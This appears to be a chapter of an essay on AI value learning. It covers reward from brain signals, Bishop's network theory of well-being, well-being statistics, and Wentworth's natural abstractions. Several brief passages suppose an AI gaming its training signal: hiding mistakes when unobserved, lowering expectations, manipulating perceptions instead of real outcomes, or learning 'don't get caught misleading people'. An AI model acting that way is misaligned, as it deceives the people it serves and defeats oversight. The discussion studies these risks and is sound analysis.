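Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020) describe a later version of the gesture experiment in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*. They gave the robot a reward of 1 when the classifier found no error signal and −0.25 when it found one. Suppose a robot with these rewards makes 900 right movements and 100 wrong ones, and the classifier is correct 70% of the time for both kinds.

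| | Movements | Receive 1 | Receive −0.25 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 900 | 630 | 270 | 0.625 |
| **Wrong** | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.125 |

The robot gets the wrong reward 300 times. Of its 340 penalties, 270 are for correct movements. If a task takes ten steps, the chance that the classifier labels all of them correctly is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

Even so, right movements still earn more on average than wrong ones, though the gap has shrunk from 1.25 to 0.5. If the decoding errors are independent, the robot can detect this gap by repeating each movement. After 25 tries each of a right and a wrong movement, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.16, or a third of the gap. Random decoding errors therefore slow the robot's learning but don't change what it eventually learns, which helps explain how agents can learn from mediocre classifiers.

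Systematic errors are more serious. People can produce error signals when they see something unusual, even if it is right. Suppose a clever but unfamiliar movement sets off the classifier 80% of the time, while a subtle fault does so only 30% of the time. The robot then earns an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 for the clever movement and 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.625 for the fault. With more practice, it would learn to favor the fault more consistently.

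Classifiers detect some mistakes more easily than others. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people as they watched an agent move through a maze. The classifier recognised 77% of errors in which the agent moved to the wrong square and 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. The difference is small, but an agent trained on this signal for long enough would have a slight incentive to do nothing when unsure.

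### Reading performance from blood oxygenation

The fNIRS work comes mainly from a group at Tufts University. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while 25 people watched or controlled agents in three simulated tasks: moving a cube with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft between flags, and playing Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Each person did three or four of the six combinations of task and role (watching or controlling), for two to five minutes each.

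When participants only watched, the agent began each attempt by playing well, and the researchers sometimes made it play badly from some point on. They labelled everything after that point as a failure, either as suboptimal or with a grade for how bad it was. They also scored each action by how far it differed, on average, from the choices of ten well-trained agents. This avoids penalizing an agent for taking one good route instead of another.

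Because blood flow lags behind brain activity, the researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows, mostly five to seven seconds long. They summarised each window with 48 numbers, such as the average and slope of each measurement, and trained classifiers to predict the label at the window's end. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a category's windows that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns a window to that category. A perfect score is 1.

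| How the researchers trained and tested the classifier | Two grades of performance | Three grades |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's data, tested on the same person** | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| **Many people's data, tested on the same people** | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| **Many people's data, tested on someone new** | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| **As above, after calibration with 20% of the new person's data** | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |
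| **Guessing** | 0.50 | 0.33 |

On a new person's data, the classifiers did little better than guessing and sometimes worse. Calibration helped, but for two grades it raised the average only from about 0.49 to 0.55. Error-related potentials seem to transfer better, at least between tasks. When Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on one simple game and tested it on the maze, it scored 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. Training on a different game gave only 0.69.

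The scores within one person may also be too high. Neighbouring fNIRS windows share several seconds of recording, so a test window can closely resemble a training window. A failure also lasts until the end of an attempt, so a classifier could do well by detecting something else that changes slowly, such as attention.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used the signal to train an agent. They took the robot-arm recordings of 21 people, along with the arm's movements at the time, and fed both to a new simulated arm as it learned to pick up a cube. The new arm learned from its own attempts as well. The researchers tried changing three quantities in its learning algorithm:

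- **Reward**, the score for a single step.
- **Action value**, the total reward the arm can expect after taking an action in a given situation.
- **Priority**, which determines how often the arm relearns from a stored experience.

They adjusted each quantity with the formula

n = β(x + c · μ)

Here x is the original quantity, c is the classifier's confidence, μ is the typical size of that quantity for the predicted grade of performance, and β sets the overall scale. Suppose an action has a value of 2, β is 1, and the typical value is 3 for good actions and 1 for bad ones. If the classifier is 70% confident that the action was good, the new value is 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1. If it is 70% confident that the action was bad, the new value is 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.7. The arm therefore becomes more likely to repeat actions classified as good.

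Changing the action values worked best, and changing all three quantities together worked about as well. Changing the priorities helped modestly. Changing the reward had almost no effect, although in the EEG experiment with the can, the arm had some success with a brain-based reward and none without it. The researchers think action values worked best because they influence the arm's behaviour most directly. The signal was most useful at the start of training, and did not help if they introduced it when the arm was already succeeding more than about 20% of the time.

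To check that the improvement came from the brain signal, the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's outputs. The more they flipped, the smaller the improvement, which supports their explanation. But flipping half the outputs of a two-grade classifier makes them random, and in the watching condition the arm then still did about as well as it did with the three-grade classifier. With the three-grade classifier, it mostly did better than the arm that had no brain signal. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from raising action values, whatever the recordings contained.

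### From performance on a task to longer-term values

*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by the same group, describes the method as using the "intrinsic human reward system". That phrase makes the method sound closer to the person's own values than it is. The sensor measures blood oxygenation in the prefrontal cortex, and the researchers chose labels that describe how well the agent was playing. Santaniello and her co-authors acknowledge in the 2026 paper that these labels may not match what the participant thought. For example, if a participant enjoyed watching the spacecraft crash, the researchers would still have labelled that recording as bad performance.

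Error-related potentials come closer to the person's own view, especially when the person supplies the labels, as with the joystick. But they still measure whether an action fits what the person expects or wants from the task at hand. Suppose a robot fetches cigarettes for the smoker who wishes he had quit. He will probably produce an error signal if it drops the packet, but not if it brings the packet smoothly. If it brings nicotine gum instead, his surprise may produce the strongest signal. A robot that learned from these signals would learn to bring him cigarettes reliably.

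A more capable agent could also reduce the signal without improving its work. It could make its mistakes when nobody was looking, or lower people's expectations until its failures no longer surprised them. In the EEG experiment with the can, the rewards for success and penalties for collisions limit this behaviour, but they work because the designers had already decided what the arm should achieve.

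These signals have some advantages over ratings. An agent can receive them without interrupting the person, and people who can't speak or press a button could provide them. They may also be more accurate when there is little time. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to label an agent's moves in a maze by pressing keys. The workers correctly labelled 53% of the wrong moves when there were 1.5 seconds between moves, but only 22% when there was half a second. This was even after the researchers removed trials in which people labelled fewer than half the moves. The comparison with EEG was not like-for-like, because the EEG came from different people in a laboratory and many of the workers said they would have liked more time.

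For questions about someone's life, however, there is usually plenty of time to ask. People can think before giving a rating and correct it later, but they can't choose to withhold an error signal or take it back. The smoker's immediate reaction might leave out his considered view that he should quit.

To show that brain signals could inform an agent about longer-term values, researchers would need labels that concern those values. They might record brain activity while people consider real choices, such as whether to accept a job or move to another city, and ask them months or years later how the choice turned out. A classifier would then have to predict those later answers, for new choices and new people, better than the ratings people gave at the time. Otherwise the recordings would add nothing beyond what researchers could learn by asking people.

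The link would also have to hold once an agent began acting on the signal. For example, a classifier might learn that people who feel calm while considering a job tend to be satisfied with it a year later. An agent rewarded for producing calm could describe every job reassuringly, and the feeling would then predict very little. Researchers could test for this by letting an agent influence some people's choices and checking whether the signal still predicted how those people later felt about their choices.

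## A good life as a self-sustaining network, and tests of that idea

An agent rewarded for producing calm can do so without improving anything else in a person's life. In ordinary life, though, calm often comes with other good things, such as steady work and reliable friends. If these things sustain one another, a value learner could aim at the whole arrangement, which would cover a long time and many parts of the person's life. In *The Network Theory of Well-Being*, Bishop (2012) argues that a person is doing well when their feelings, attitudes, traits and successes form a network whose parts cause one another.

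A network of causes exists in the world, so a system might be able to find it in data, as biologists find species, without anyone first telling it whether hedonism or a rival theory is right.

### How one good thing leads to another

Bishop begins with a woman called Felicity. She has a happy relationship and close friends, enjoys playing racquetball, which keeps her fit, and is successful and satisfied at work. Most people would say that her life is going well. They would mention facts about both her mind and her circumstances, and philosophers usually try to work out which of these really matter. Bishop thinks they don't have to choose, because the facts are causally connected. Felicity's optimism and her friends' support help her succeed at work. Her success makes her more confident and optimistic, and strengthens some of her relationships. Exercise gives her energy and good moods, which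 help her to keep exercising. Bishop calls a set of facts that support one another in this way a positive causal network.

Bishop draws on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's "broaden and build" hypothesis. Fredrickson proposes that positive emotions widen the range of thoughts and actions that occur to people, which leads them to build skills, friendships and other resources that last much longer than the emotions. Bishop adds that these resources tend to complete a cycle by bringing success and, with it, more positive emotion.

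Evidence supports several of the links. In laboratory experiments, people put in a good mood are more likely to start a conversation with a stranger, and they rate candidates more highly in simulated job interviews. People who report more positive feelings also make a better impression, even on strangers who only see them on video. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae found that extraversion predicted positive feelings and life satisfaction ten years later.

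The experiments show that mood can cause sociable behaviour, but only over a short time. In the ten-year study, a stable temperament could have produced both the extraversion and the later happiness. A self-sustaining loop requires all the links to work in the same person for months or years, and neither kind of evidence shows that. Bishop accepts that people can reasonably question any single link, and calls his diagram of the friendship network an idealised and incomplete hypothesis.

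Bishop also notes that success usually makes people feel good only if they perceive it as success. This complicates his answer to Nozick's experience machine. He counts real achievements and relationships as parts of the network, so someone in the machine lacks them and is worse off than someone with the same experiences in the real world. But if perceived success produces the good feelings, false perceptions could sustain much of the network. An AI system that strengthened whichever links were easiest to strengthen might therefore work on Felicity's impression of her career rather than the career itself.

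### Clusters that hold together

The idea of a self-maintaining cluster comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd. Chemists can define water as H₂O, but many categories in biology and medicine have no single defining feature. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) describes a homeostatic property cluster as a family of properties that often occur together because some favour the presence of others, because an underlying mechanism maintains them all, or both. The clustering must also have important effects. Scientists have to discover which properties belong to the cluster and can't settle this by definition.

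Health is one of Boyd's examples. A healthy person usually sleeps well, has plenty of energy and recovers quickly from infections, but someone can lack one of these and still be healthy. Some people are neither definitely healthy nor definitely unhealthy, and knowing everything about them wouldn't settle it. Boyd thinks this vagueness is unavoidable, because a precise cut-off would make doctors treat some differences that explain nothing as important. Similarly, species have blurred edges because a new species evolves through populations that are intermediate between it and the old one.

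Before trying to improve someone's life, an AI system would need to know whether the good features of that life cause one another or share an underlying cause. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, De Canson argues that if individual diseases are natural kinds, an underlying mechanism holds each one together. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage the insulation around nerve fibres. This immune attack explains why patients can lose vision, why lesions appear on their scans and why drugs that dampen the immune system often help. Treating one symptom would not stop the damage.

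Well-being could work the same way. If a sunny temperament gives Felicity both her good moods and her friends, introducing her to more people might not change her mood. If Bishop is right about her network, new friends should improve her mood, and perhaps her work. Her moods and friendships would be correlated in either case, so a learner would have to observe what happened after one of them changed to tell which explanation is right.

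### Strength, fragments and borderline cases

Bishop measures a network's strength by how robust it is, meaning how long it can last and in how wide a range of plausible environments. He compares a network to a running engine, which is stronger if it is harder to stop. A network usually becomes stronger when its parts become more intense, as when a friendship deepens, or when it gains new parts, such as a hobby.

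People without a positive network can still be better or worse off. In Bishop's example, George has no such network, but his life may go better if he watches a Harold Lloyd comedy than if he broods on his latest misery. Bishop calls George's enjoyment a fragment, a type of state that could be a significant link in a positive network for him, given his personality and goals. The same thing can be a fragment for one person and not for another. Arthur, a misanthrope, is incapable of thriving in close relationships, so merely having a friend does not make his life better. A system designed to help Arthur would have to know which networks he could ever have, and it could not observe this directly from his life so far.

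There is no sharp line between networks and fragments. Bishop imagines a woman called Joy, whose life is going very well, and a series of copies of her, each missing one more causal link than the last. Any two neighbours in the series are almost equally well off. For some women partway along, there is no fact about whether they have a positive network, and women further along have only fragments. Boyd finds the same vagueness in health.

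Vagueness about who has a network need not be much of a problem for a value learner, but the learner also has to compare lives. Bishop says well-being is a function of the strength of a person's networks and fragments, but does not specify the function. If a woman could have either one very robust network or a weaker one with many separate pleasures, the learner would need to know how to weigh those pleasures against the difference in robustness.

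Maximising robustness also has risks. A system might reduce a man's life to a few habits and comforts that almost nothing could disturb, or alter a widow's brain so that grief never interrupted her work or her friendships. In ordinary conditions, richer networks are usually stronger, which gives some protection against the narrow life in the first example. But a capable system could change the conditions, for instance by making the man's surroundings so predictable that he never needed a second friend. A machine told to maximise robustness would also be ignoring Bishop's advice, reported in Government Executive's *Well-Being is a Network of Characteristics We Can Build For Ourselves* (2015), that people should forget about aiming at any one goal.

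The theory also depends on how connected the parts of most people's lives are. A review of Bishop's 2015 book *The Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the best and worst lives may well form networks, while ordinary lives might consist mostly of fragments, such as success at work alongside trouble at home. The reviewer thinks Bishop's evidence rules out extreme fragmentation. But the more fragmented ordinary lives are, the less reason there is to think well-being in general consists in having a network.

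### Networks of misery

A bad life can also sustain itself. Someone who sleeps badly may be too tired to see friends, become lonely and then sleep worse. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has proposed that mental disorders such as depression consist of symptoms that keep one another going in this way.

A toy model shows why causal structure alone cannot distinguish Felicity from someone who is stuck in misery. The model scores a person's mood and friendships from −1 to +1, where zero is neutral, and each month both scores move to their average. If both start at +1, or both at −1, they stay there. Without the links, each score would halve every month, so after five months a score of +1 would have fallen to 0.03 and a score of −1 would have risen to −0.03. The links therefore make both the good and the bad starting point last longer.

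Miller (2022) notes in *Well-being Monism Defended* that Bishop regards some cases of ill-being as vicious networks, though he offers no full theory of ill-being. Bishop therefore needs a separate test of which networks are positive. He counts a network as positive if it contains relatively more states that feel good, that tend to bring about states that feel good, or that the person or their culture values.

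These criteria depend on the targets that the network seemed to replace. To apply the first two, a system would need to measure valence, which Bishop treats as too basic to analyse. To apply the third, it would need to find out what a person values, which was the original problem. The causal network would help it see which things go together in someone's life, but it would need another way to judge whether those things are good.

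Bishop doesn't say how to weigh the criteria against one another either. In *Feelin' Groovy*, on The Brains Blog, he says that sullenly and mechanically getting richer and richer isn't enough to give Scrooge well-being. But Scrooge presumably values his money, and so does the society around him.

| Criterion | Felicity's career | Scrooge's fortune |
|---|---|---|
| **It feels good** | Yes | No |
| **It tends to lead to good feelings** | Yes | No |
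| **The person values it** | Yes | Yes |
| **The culture values it** | Yes | Yes |

To agree with Bishop about Scrooge, a value learner would have to give more weight to the first two criteria than to the last two. The more weight it gives the first two, the closer it comes to hedonism.

The criterion about culture is especially risky. Suppose a society admires obedient wives. A woman's obedience wins approval, the approval makes her feel secure, and feeling secure makes it easier to obey. This network could count as positive even if she would have rejected the arrangement had she known of any other. It resembles Gabriel's case of people in poor circumstances who learn to want less, except that here other people's approval also helps keep the arrangement in place.

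In his 2015 book, Bishop discusses Josef, a wicked and sadistic man with a robust positive network. On The Brains Blog, he replies to such cases that the theory may conflict with some people's intuitions, but that its success in explaining everything else outweighs this. He has a good case about Josef, because a person can be well off without being good. However, an AI system that served only Josef's well-being would help him stay successfully cruel, so it would need a different standard to protect his victims.

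The most serious published criticism concerns why anyone should want a positive network. Bishop argues that his theory fits common sense about as well as its rivals do, and should be preferred because it makes much better sense of positive psychology, the scientific study of well-being. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why this advantage should change what parents want for their children. Someone convinced by Aristotle's account of a good life might accept that psychologists study self-sustaining networks and still want their children to be virtuous.

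The reviewer considers the reply that people already care about something they call well-being, and science only tells them what it is. Bishop similarly argues in *The Normative and the Descriptive*, on The Brains Blog, that a person's well-being is valuable for that person and is identical to their networks and fragments, so those networks and fragments are valuable. He declines to explain why they are valuable, because that would require a general theory of value, and all such theories are very controversial.

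The argument is valid, but it will not convince anyone who doubts that a positive network is what they care about, because they will also doubt that it is the same thing as well-being. Psychological evidence cannot remove this doubt, because it concerns which states cause which. A designer could still reasonably choose positive networks as a target, but would be relying on a judgement about value as well as a scientific discovery.

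### Clusters without a mechanism

Slater (2015) argues in *Natural Kindness* that a natural kind does not need a causal mechanism to hold it together, and that having one is not enough. For example, a thermostat keeps a guest room at a steady temperature only while it has power. If the wiring is unreliable, the owner could build a robot to switch it back on, but then something would have to keep the robot working.

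Other groupings are stable without any such mechanism. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, who cites a belief among anthropologists that all people of entirely Native American heritage have blood type O or A. The explanation is that their ancestors were a small band that included nobody with the B variant. Although this was an accident of history, a doctor today could rely on the pattern as long as it holds.

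Slater therefore requires only that the properties be "cliquish", meaning that the presence of some makes the others likely. If Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the mall, their friends Sarah and Tim are probably there too, even if none of them stays long. Similarly, if someone has close friends, plenty of energy and absorbing work, we might be able to predict that they are also optimistic. That person could lose all of these next year without weakening the general pattern. Bishop's robustness, by contrast, concerns how long a particular person's network can last. On Slater's account, well-being could be a natural kind even if few people kept it for long.

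This would make the scientific part of Bishop's theory easier to defend. Researchers would have to show that people who have some parts of the cluster usually have the rest, and that this would remain true under the changes that matter for their purposes. They would not have to prove that Felicity's optimism and her success cause each other.

Slater allows different fields to be concerned with different changes. An emergency doctor needs to know what would have happened if a patient had arrived sooner, but not what would have happened if humans had evolved differently. A psychologist who surveys well-being might want a pattern that would persist through a recession. For a powerful AI system, the relevant changes would also include those the system itself could make, such as supplying artificial company or stimulating someone's brain. The woman with the thalamic electrode had intense pleasure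 while she neglected her family and her hygiene, so at least one such change can separate pleasure from the rest of the cluster. If Slater is right, well-being might be a natural kind for psychologists but not for an AI system trying to maximise it.

### How closely pleasure and meaning go together

On either account, the parts of a good life should be correlated. Psychologists often distinguish hedonic well-being, which covers pleasant feelings and satisfaction, from eudaimonic well-being, which includes meaning and personal growth. In *Different Types of Well-Being?* (2016), David Disabato and colleagues compared the two using questionnaires from 7,617 people in 109 countries. They found a correlation of 0.96 and concluded that the questionnaires were measuring a single overarching kind of well-being. The result was similar in each of seven world regions.

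The figure of 0.96 is a latent correlation, which means an estimate of how strongly the two qualities would correlate if researchers could measure them without error. A simple version of the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. If both have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.77, for example, the corrected value is

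0.77 / √(0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.96

At this level of correlation, someone one standard deviation above average on one quality should be about 0.96 standard deviations above average on the other, with a typical error of only 0.28. Very few people would have a deeply meaningful life without being happy with it. A value learner might then use either quality as evidence of the other.

Other research has found a weaker connection. In 2002, Corey Keyes, Dov Shmotkin and Carol Ryff reported a latent correlation of 0.84 between the two qualities among 3,032 Americans. Squaring the correlations shows that the qualities share 71% of their variation in the American study, compared with 92% in the later one. Mohsen Joshanloo has argued that the usual statistical method exaggerates the overlap because it assigns each question to only one quality. If a question reflects both, the method can account for this only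 by raising the correlation between them. When he let questions count towards both qualities, the estimated correlation was lower.

The hedonic measures in these comparisons also cover more than pleasure. They normally include satisfaction with life as a whole, and people who find their lives meaningful are likely to consider that when they rate their satisfaction. A correlation of 0.96 therefore does not show that pleasant moments and meaning nearly always go together. In a 2013 survey of 397 American adults, Roy Baumeister and colleagues found that people with happier lives generally also had more meaningful ones, but that worry and stress were associated with more meaning and less happiness. A system that reduced people's stress by taking away their responsibilities could make their lives happier but less meaningful.

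Even a very high correlation would not establish its cause. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues showed by simulation that if separate mental abilities help one another develop, test scores can look as though one general ability lies behind them all. Likewise, if friendships, optimism and achievements support one another, as Bishop's theory holds, they could look like a single quality in a questionnaire. But a cheerful temperament or a habit of ticking the higher boxes could produce the same correlations.

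Tyler VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt developed a test of one of these explanations and applied it to a standard five-question life satisfaction questionnaire. If one hidden quality produced all five answers, and only that quality affected how long people lived, then each answer should predict death rates in proportion to how well it reflected the quality. The data strongly contradicted this. Even these five questions do not seem to measure a single quality with its own effects, so a system trained to raise the total score could do so in ways that lose some of the benefits.

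### Whether the pattern holds across countries

The first main results of the Global Flourishing Study, which VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues published in 2025, cover more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. The researchers planned to survey the same people every year for five years. Their index averages the answers to twelve questions, two for each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial stability.

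An index can include all these areas whether or not they form a natural cluster. Someone who scores 7 in every area has the same average as someone who scores 10 in three areas and 4 in the others. A system told to raise the average might improve a man's finances in ways that damage his friendships, and record no loss.

Indonesia had the highest average in the study and Japan the lowest, but countries that did well in one area often did less well in another. Richer countries tended to have greater financial security, while several middle-income countries scored higher for meaning and relationships. Similarly, a 2014 analysis of data from 132 countries by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning. These differences are compatible with the high correlations within each region. Within a country, people who find more meaning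 in life may also be more satisfied, while national averages differ for other reasons, such as how religious people are.

The relationship between flourishing and age also varies by country. Averaged across countries, flourishing was fairly flat from 18 to 49 and higher at older ages. But it was lower among older people in Poland and Tanzania, and lowest in middle age in Japan and Kenya. A system that used data from most countries to learn that life tends to improve after 50 would be wrong about Poland.

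These first comparisons have limits. The old and the young in a single survey grew up at different times, so ageing may not explain the differences between them. People in different countries may also use the same scale differently, just as question wording helped create the apparent split between mood and life evaluation at higher incomes. Repeated surveys can test Bishop's theory better. If he is right, people whose friendships improve one year should tend to have better moods the next, and people whose moods improve should tend to gain friends. A weaker link between friendship and mood in some countries would suggest that the cluster depends on local conditions, which Slater's account allows.

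Some philosophers doubt that well-being is a single category. Polly Mitchell and Anna Alexandrova argue that people use several legitimate concepts of it in different contexts, and that nothing unites every case. Miller replies that Bishop's theory can accommodate this variety while treating well-being as one thing. A network can include mood, relationships and achievement, so researchers who measure different parts of it may all be studying the same condition. This reply is plausible if the parts are connected, but if they aren't in some countries or in some people's lives, a network that included all of them would be little more than a list.

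### Predicting how satisfied people are

Another way to look for a category is to test how well machines can predict it. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025), Ekaterina Oparina and colleagues used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compared ordinary regression, which adds up the separate effects of factors such as income and health, with more flexible methods that can also detect thresholds and combinations. The flexible methods could detect, for instance, that money matters more to people in poor health.

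The flexible methods predicted only slightly better. Giving the models far more information about each person helped more, roughly doubling the predictive power of both approaches. Health, material conditions and social relationships mattered most, as earlier researchers had already found. This is modestly encouraging for value learning, because a system could learn from data, without a theory of well-being, that friendships and health matter to people.

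Predictions for individuals remained poor. Researchers usually report predictive power as R², the share of the variation between people that a model explains. Suppose, for illustration, that better data raise R² from 0.15 to 0.30, and that life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale. The typical error would fall from 2 × √0.85, or about 1.8 points, to 2 × √0.70, or about 1.7. Even with twice the R², a model could still regularly misclassify a fairly satisfied person as fairly dissatisfied.

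Some of the remaining error is noise, because people don't answer the same question the same way every time. Richard Lucas and Brent Donnellan estimated in 2012 that single questions about life satisfaction have a reliability of about 0.7, so even a perfect model could reach an R² of only about 0.7. The models in Oparina's study scored well below that, so much of what makes people satisfied is probably missing from the surveys, or differs too much between people for the models to capture.

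The flexible methods' small improvement over ordinary regression is only weak evidence against Bishop's theory. Although the parts of a network work together and can cause one another, their effects on satisfaction may simply add up, and ordinary regression would then predict just as well. The small improvement does count against the idea that good lives share some combination of circumstances that surveys already record but researchers have overlooked.

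Language models learn about human lives mainly from text, so they might have learned things that the surveys leave out. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking four leading models of the time to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models had learned the broad associations between life satisfaction and income and health, but their predictions were less accurate for countries poorly represented in their training data. Newer models may do better, so the size of the errors is probably out of date.

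A further experiment suggested that the models went wrong because they relied more on similarities in wording than on an understanding of how the ideas were related. Giving the models research findings from the poorly represented countries reduced the errors substantially but did not remove them.

If well-being were a natural abstraction, different learning systems should learn much the same category even from different data. The results give some support to this for the main ingredients of well-being, since statistical models trained on surveys and language models trained largely on text both associated health and income with satisfaction. There is less support for agreement on how those ingredients combine in a particular person's life. A language model trained on a lot of text about office workers in Ohio and almost none about farmers in rural Tanzania might correctly predict that both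 groups value their health, but still be wrong about how much a farmer would give up for a higher income.

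## Finding "human flourishing" among an AI's own concepts

The language models that linked health and income to life satisfaction learned those links from ordinary text, without being given a definition of a good life. Some researchers hope this will make value learning much easier. A system that models the world well enough may form the concept of human flourishing by itself, as it forms concepts of trees and traffic jams. Its designers would then only have to find the concept inside the system and make it the goal.

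This hope rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed. According to the hypothesis, some ways of summarising the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at them. In 2020 Wentworth described how this could produce an AI with good goals almost by default. Developers first train a system to predict a huge amount of unlabelled data. Much of that data concerns people, whose behaviour depends on what they value, so the system forms a concept of human values. The developers then show it some labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. The system already has the concept, so this second stage only has to connect the labels to it. Wentworth put the chance of this working at about 10%.

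The labels are a weak point because labellers make mistakes. If they judge 1,000 outcomes and get 50 wrong, a system that has learned what people really value will agree with 950 of the labels. A system that has learned to predict the labellers can agree with all 1,000, so training on the labels alone favours the second system. Wentworth hoped that real values would be the simpler concept, and that noise in training would make the system less likely to learn the more complicated one.

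Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn as the brain does, is sceptical of this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. For example, "don't mislead people" may be no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a system to learn the second rule first, because people get visibly annoyed when they catch a deception.

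Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural concept even though they are messy, just as trees are. The biology of an oak is complicated, but "tree" is still a useful concept because it captures what we can learn from one tree about other trees far away. He thinks "human values" similarly captures what we can learn from one person's values about a stranger's. His rough test is whether people can grasp a concept from a few examples without a formal definition. Trees pass easily, and he thought human values did too.

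He later said that his 2020 argument had poorly communicated an important distinction. He claims that the things people value are natural abstractions, which is a much weaker claim than saying that "human values" is itself one, and he is agnostic about the stronger claim. If a woman values her garden, her work and her children, an AI would probably share her concepts of all three. But it might have no ready-made concept of how she weighs them against one another, and it would need that information to act for her.

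### Recovering the bias of a coin

The hypothesis needs a precise account of when two minds will share a concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer one. A latent is a hidden quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Independence.** Once you know the latent, the observations tell you nothing more about one another.
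- **Redundancy.** You can still recover the latent after dropping any one observation.

If Λ is the latent and X₁ to Xₙ are the observations, the conditions are

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

H(Λ | all the observations except Xᵢ) ≈ 0, for every i

where H measures how much uncertainty about Λ remains.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who doesn't know this, and considers every bias equally likely, gives the first toss a 1/2 chance of heads. If it lands heads, they should raise their estimate for the second toss to 2/3, so each toss carries information about the next. Someone who knows the bias will say 70% whatever the earlier tosses were, so the bias meets the independence condition for any number of tosses.

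The coin's bias approximately meets the redundancy condition only when there are enough tosses. After two heads and a tail, the obvious estimate of the bias is 2/3, but dropping the tail changes it to 1 and dropping one of the heads changes it to 1/2. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimate is 0.700, and dropping any single toss changes it by less than 0.001. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent over the thousand tosses but not over the three.

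Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem uses a stricter version of redundancy, in which each observation alone must be enough to recover the latent. A single toss isn't enough to recover the bias, but we can treat the first 500 tosses as one observation and the last 500 as another. We can then estimate the bias from either batch with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02.

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latents. Both latents make the two batches independent. If Alice's is also redundant in the strict sense, then it can be worked out from Bob's. Each batch reveals Alice's latent, so the batches share that information, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share, or they would not be independent given it. This isn't guaranteed if Alice's latent isn't redundant, because Bob could use either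 batch as his latent, and she would need to be able to recover hers from each one. With approximate conditions, the result holds approximately.

If flourishing were a natural latent, an AI that predicted human lives as well as people do would have the information needed to reconstruct it, as long as the AI's own latents also made the observations independent. But the theorem does not guarantee that the AI stores this information in one place. Bob's latent, for example, might be a long list of facts from which he could calculate the bias, but which doesn't include the bias itself. Designers who wanted to point to the concept of flourishing would still have to find out how to calculate it from what the AI stores.

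### Whether a good life meets the conditions

We can apply the two conditions to the statement "this life is going well", with a person's work, friendships, health and mood as the observations. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that half of all lives are going well. Each of the four areas is good with probability 0.8 in those lives and 0.3 in the others. We also assume, for now, that the areas are independent once we know whether a life is going well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a life is going well, given the observations.

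| Areas that are good | Using all four areas | After dropping a good one | After dropping a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four** | 98% | 95% | – |
| **Three** | 84% | 67% | 95% |
| **Two** | 37% | 18% | 67% |
| **One** | 6% | 2% | 18% |
| **None** | 1% | – | 2% |

For most of these lives, ignoring any one of the four areas would not change our verdict. The exception is the person with two good areas and two bad ones, whose life seems to be going badly until we ignore one of the bad areas. With these numbers, about a fifth of people are in this position. The redundancy condition holds fairly well for clear cases but fails for the mixed lives where a value learner would most need guidance.

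The independence assumption is less realistic. A back injury worsens someone's mood even if their life is going well overall, so health remains relevant to mood after we account for that. If Bishop is right that the parts of a good life cause one another, such direct links are common.

Physics has a similar problem and a standard solution. In a gas at equilibrium, neighbouring regions affect each other directly, but widely separated regions are independent given the temperature, and we can work out the temperature from any one of them. Wentworth and Lorell use this as their central example of a natural latent. Similarly, we could compare years of a life that are far apart. If a woman's life is going well in a lasting way, that should be apparent from either 2010 or 2020.

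However, those two years would also share other things, such as her cheerful temperament, a chronic illness or a large inheritance. A natural latent has to include everything the observations share, because otherwise the observations would not be independent given it. So flourishing would be at most one part of the natural latent, and somebody would have to separate it from the rest.

The general pattern of good lives is a better candidate than the state of any one life. A particular dog may have three legs, but in any group of a thousand dogs, most will have four. Similarly, in any large random group of people, the satisfied ones should tend to have friends and good health. Two AI systems that learned from different groups could then agree on what a good life usually includes, at least if both groups came from similar countries. They could still disagree about a man who has given up his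 friends for his work.

### What the learner contributes

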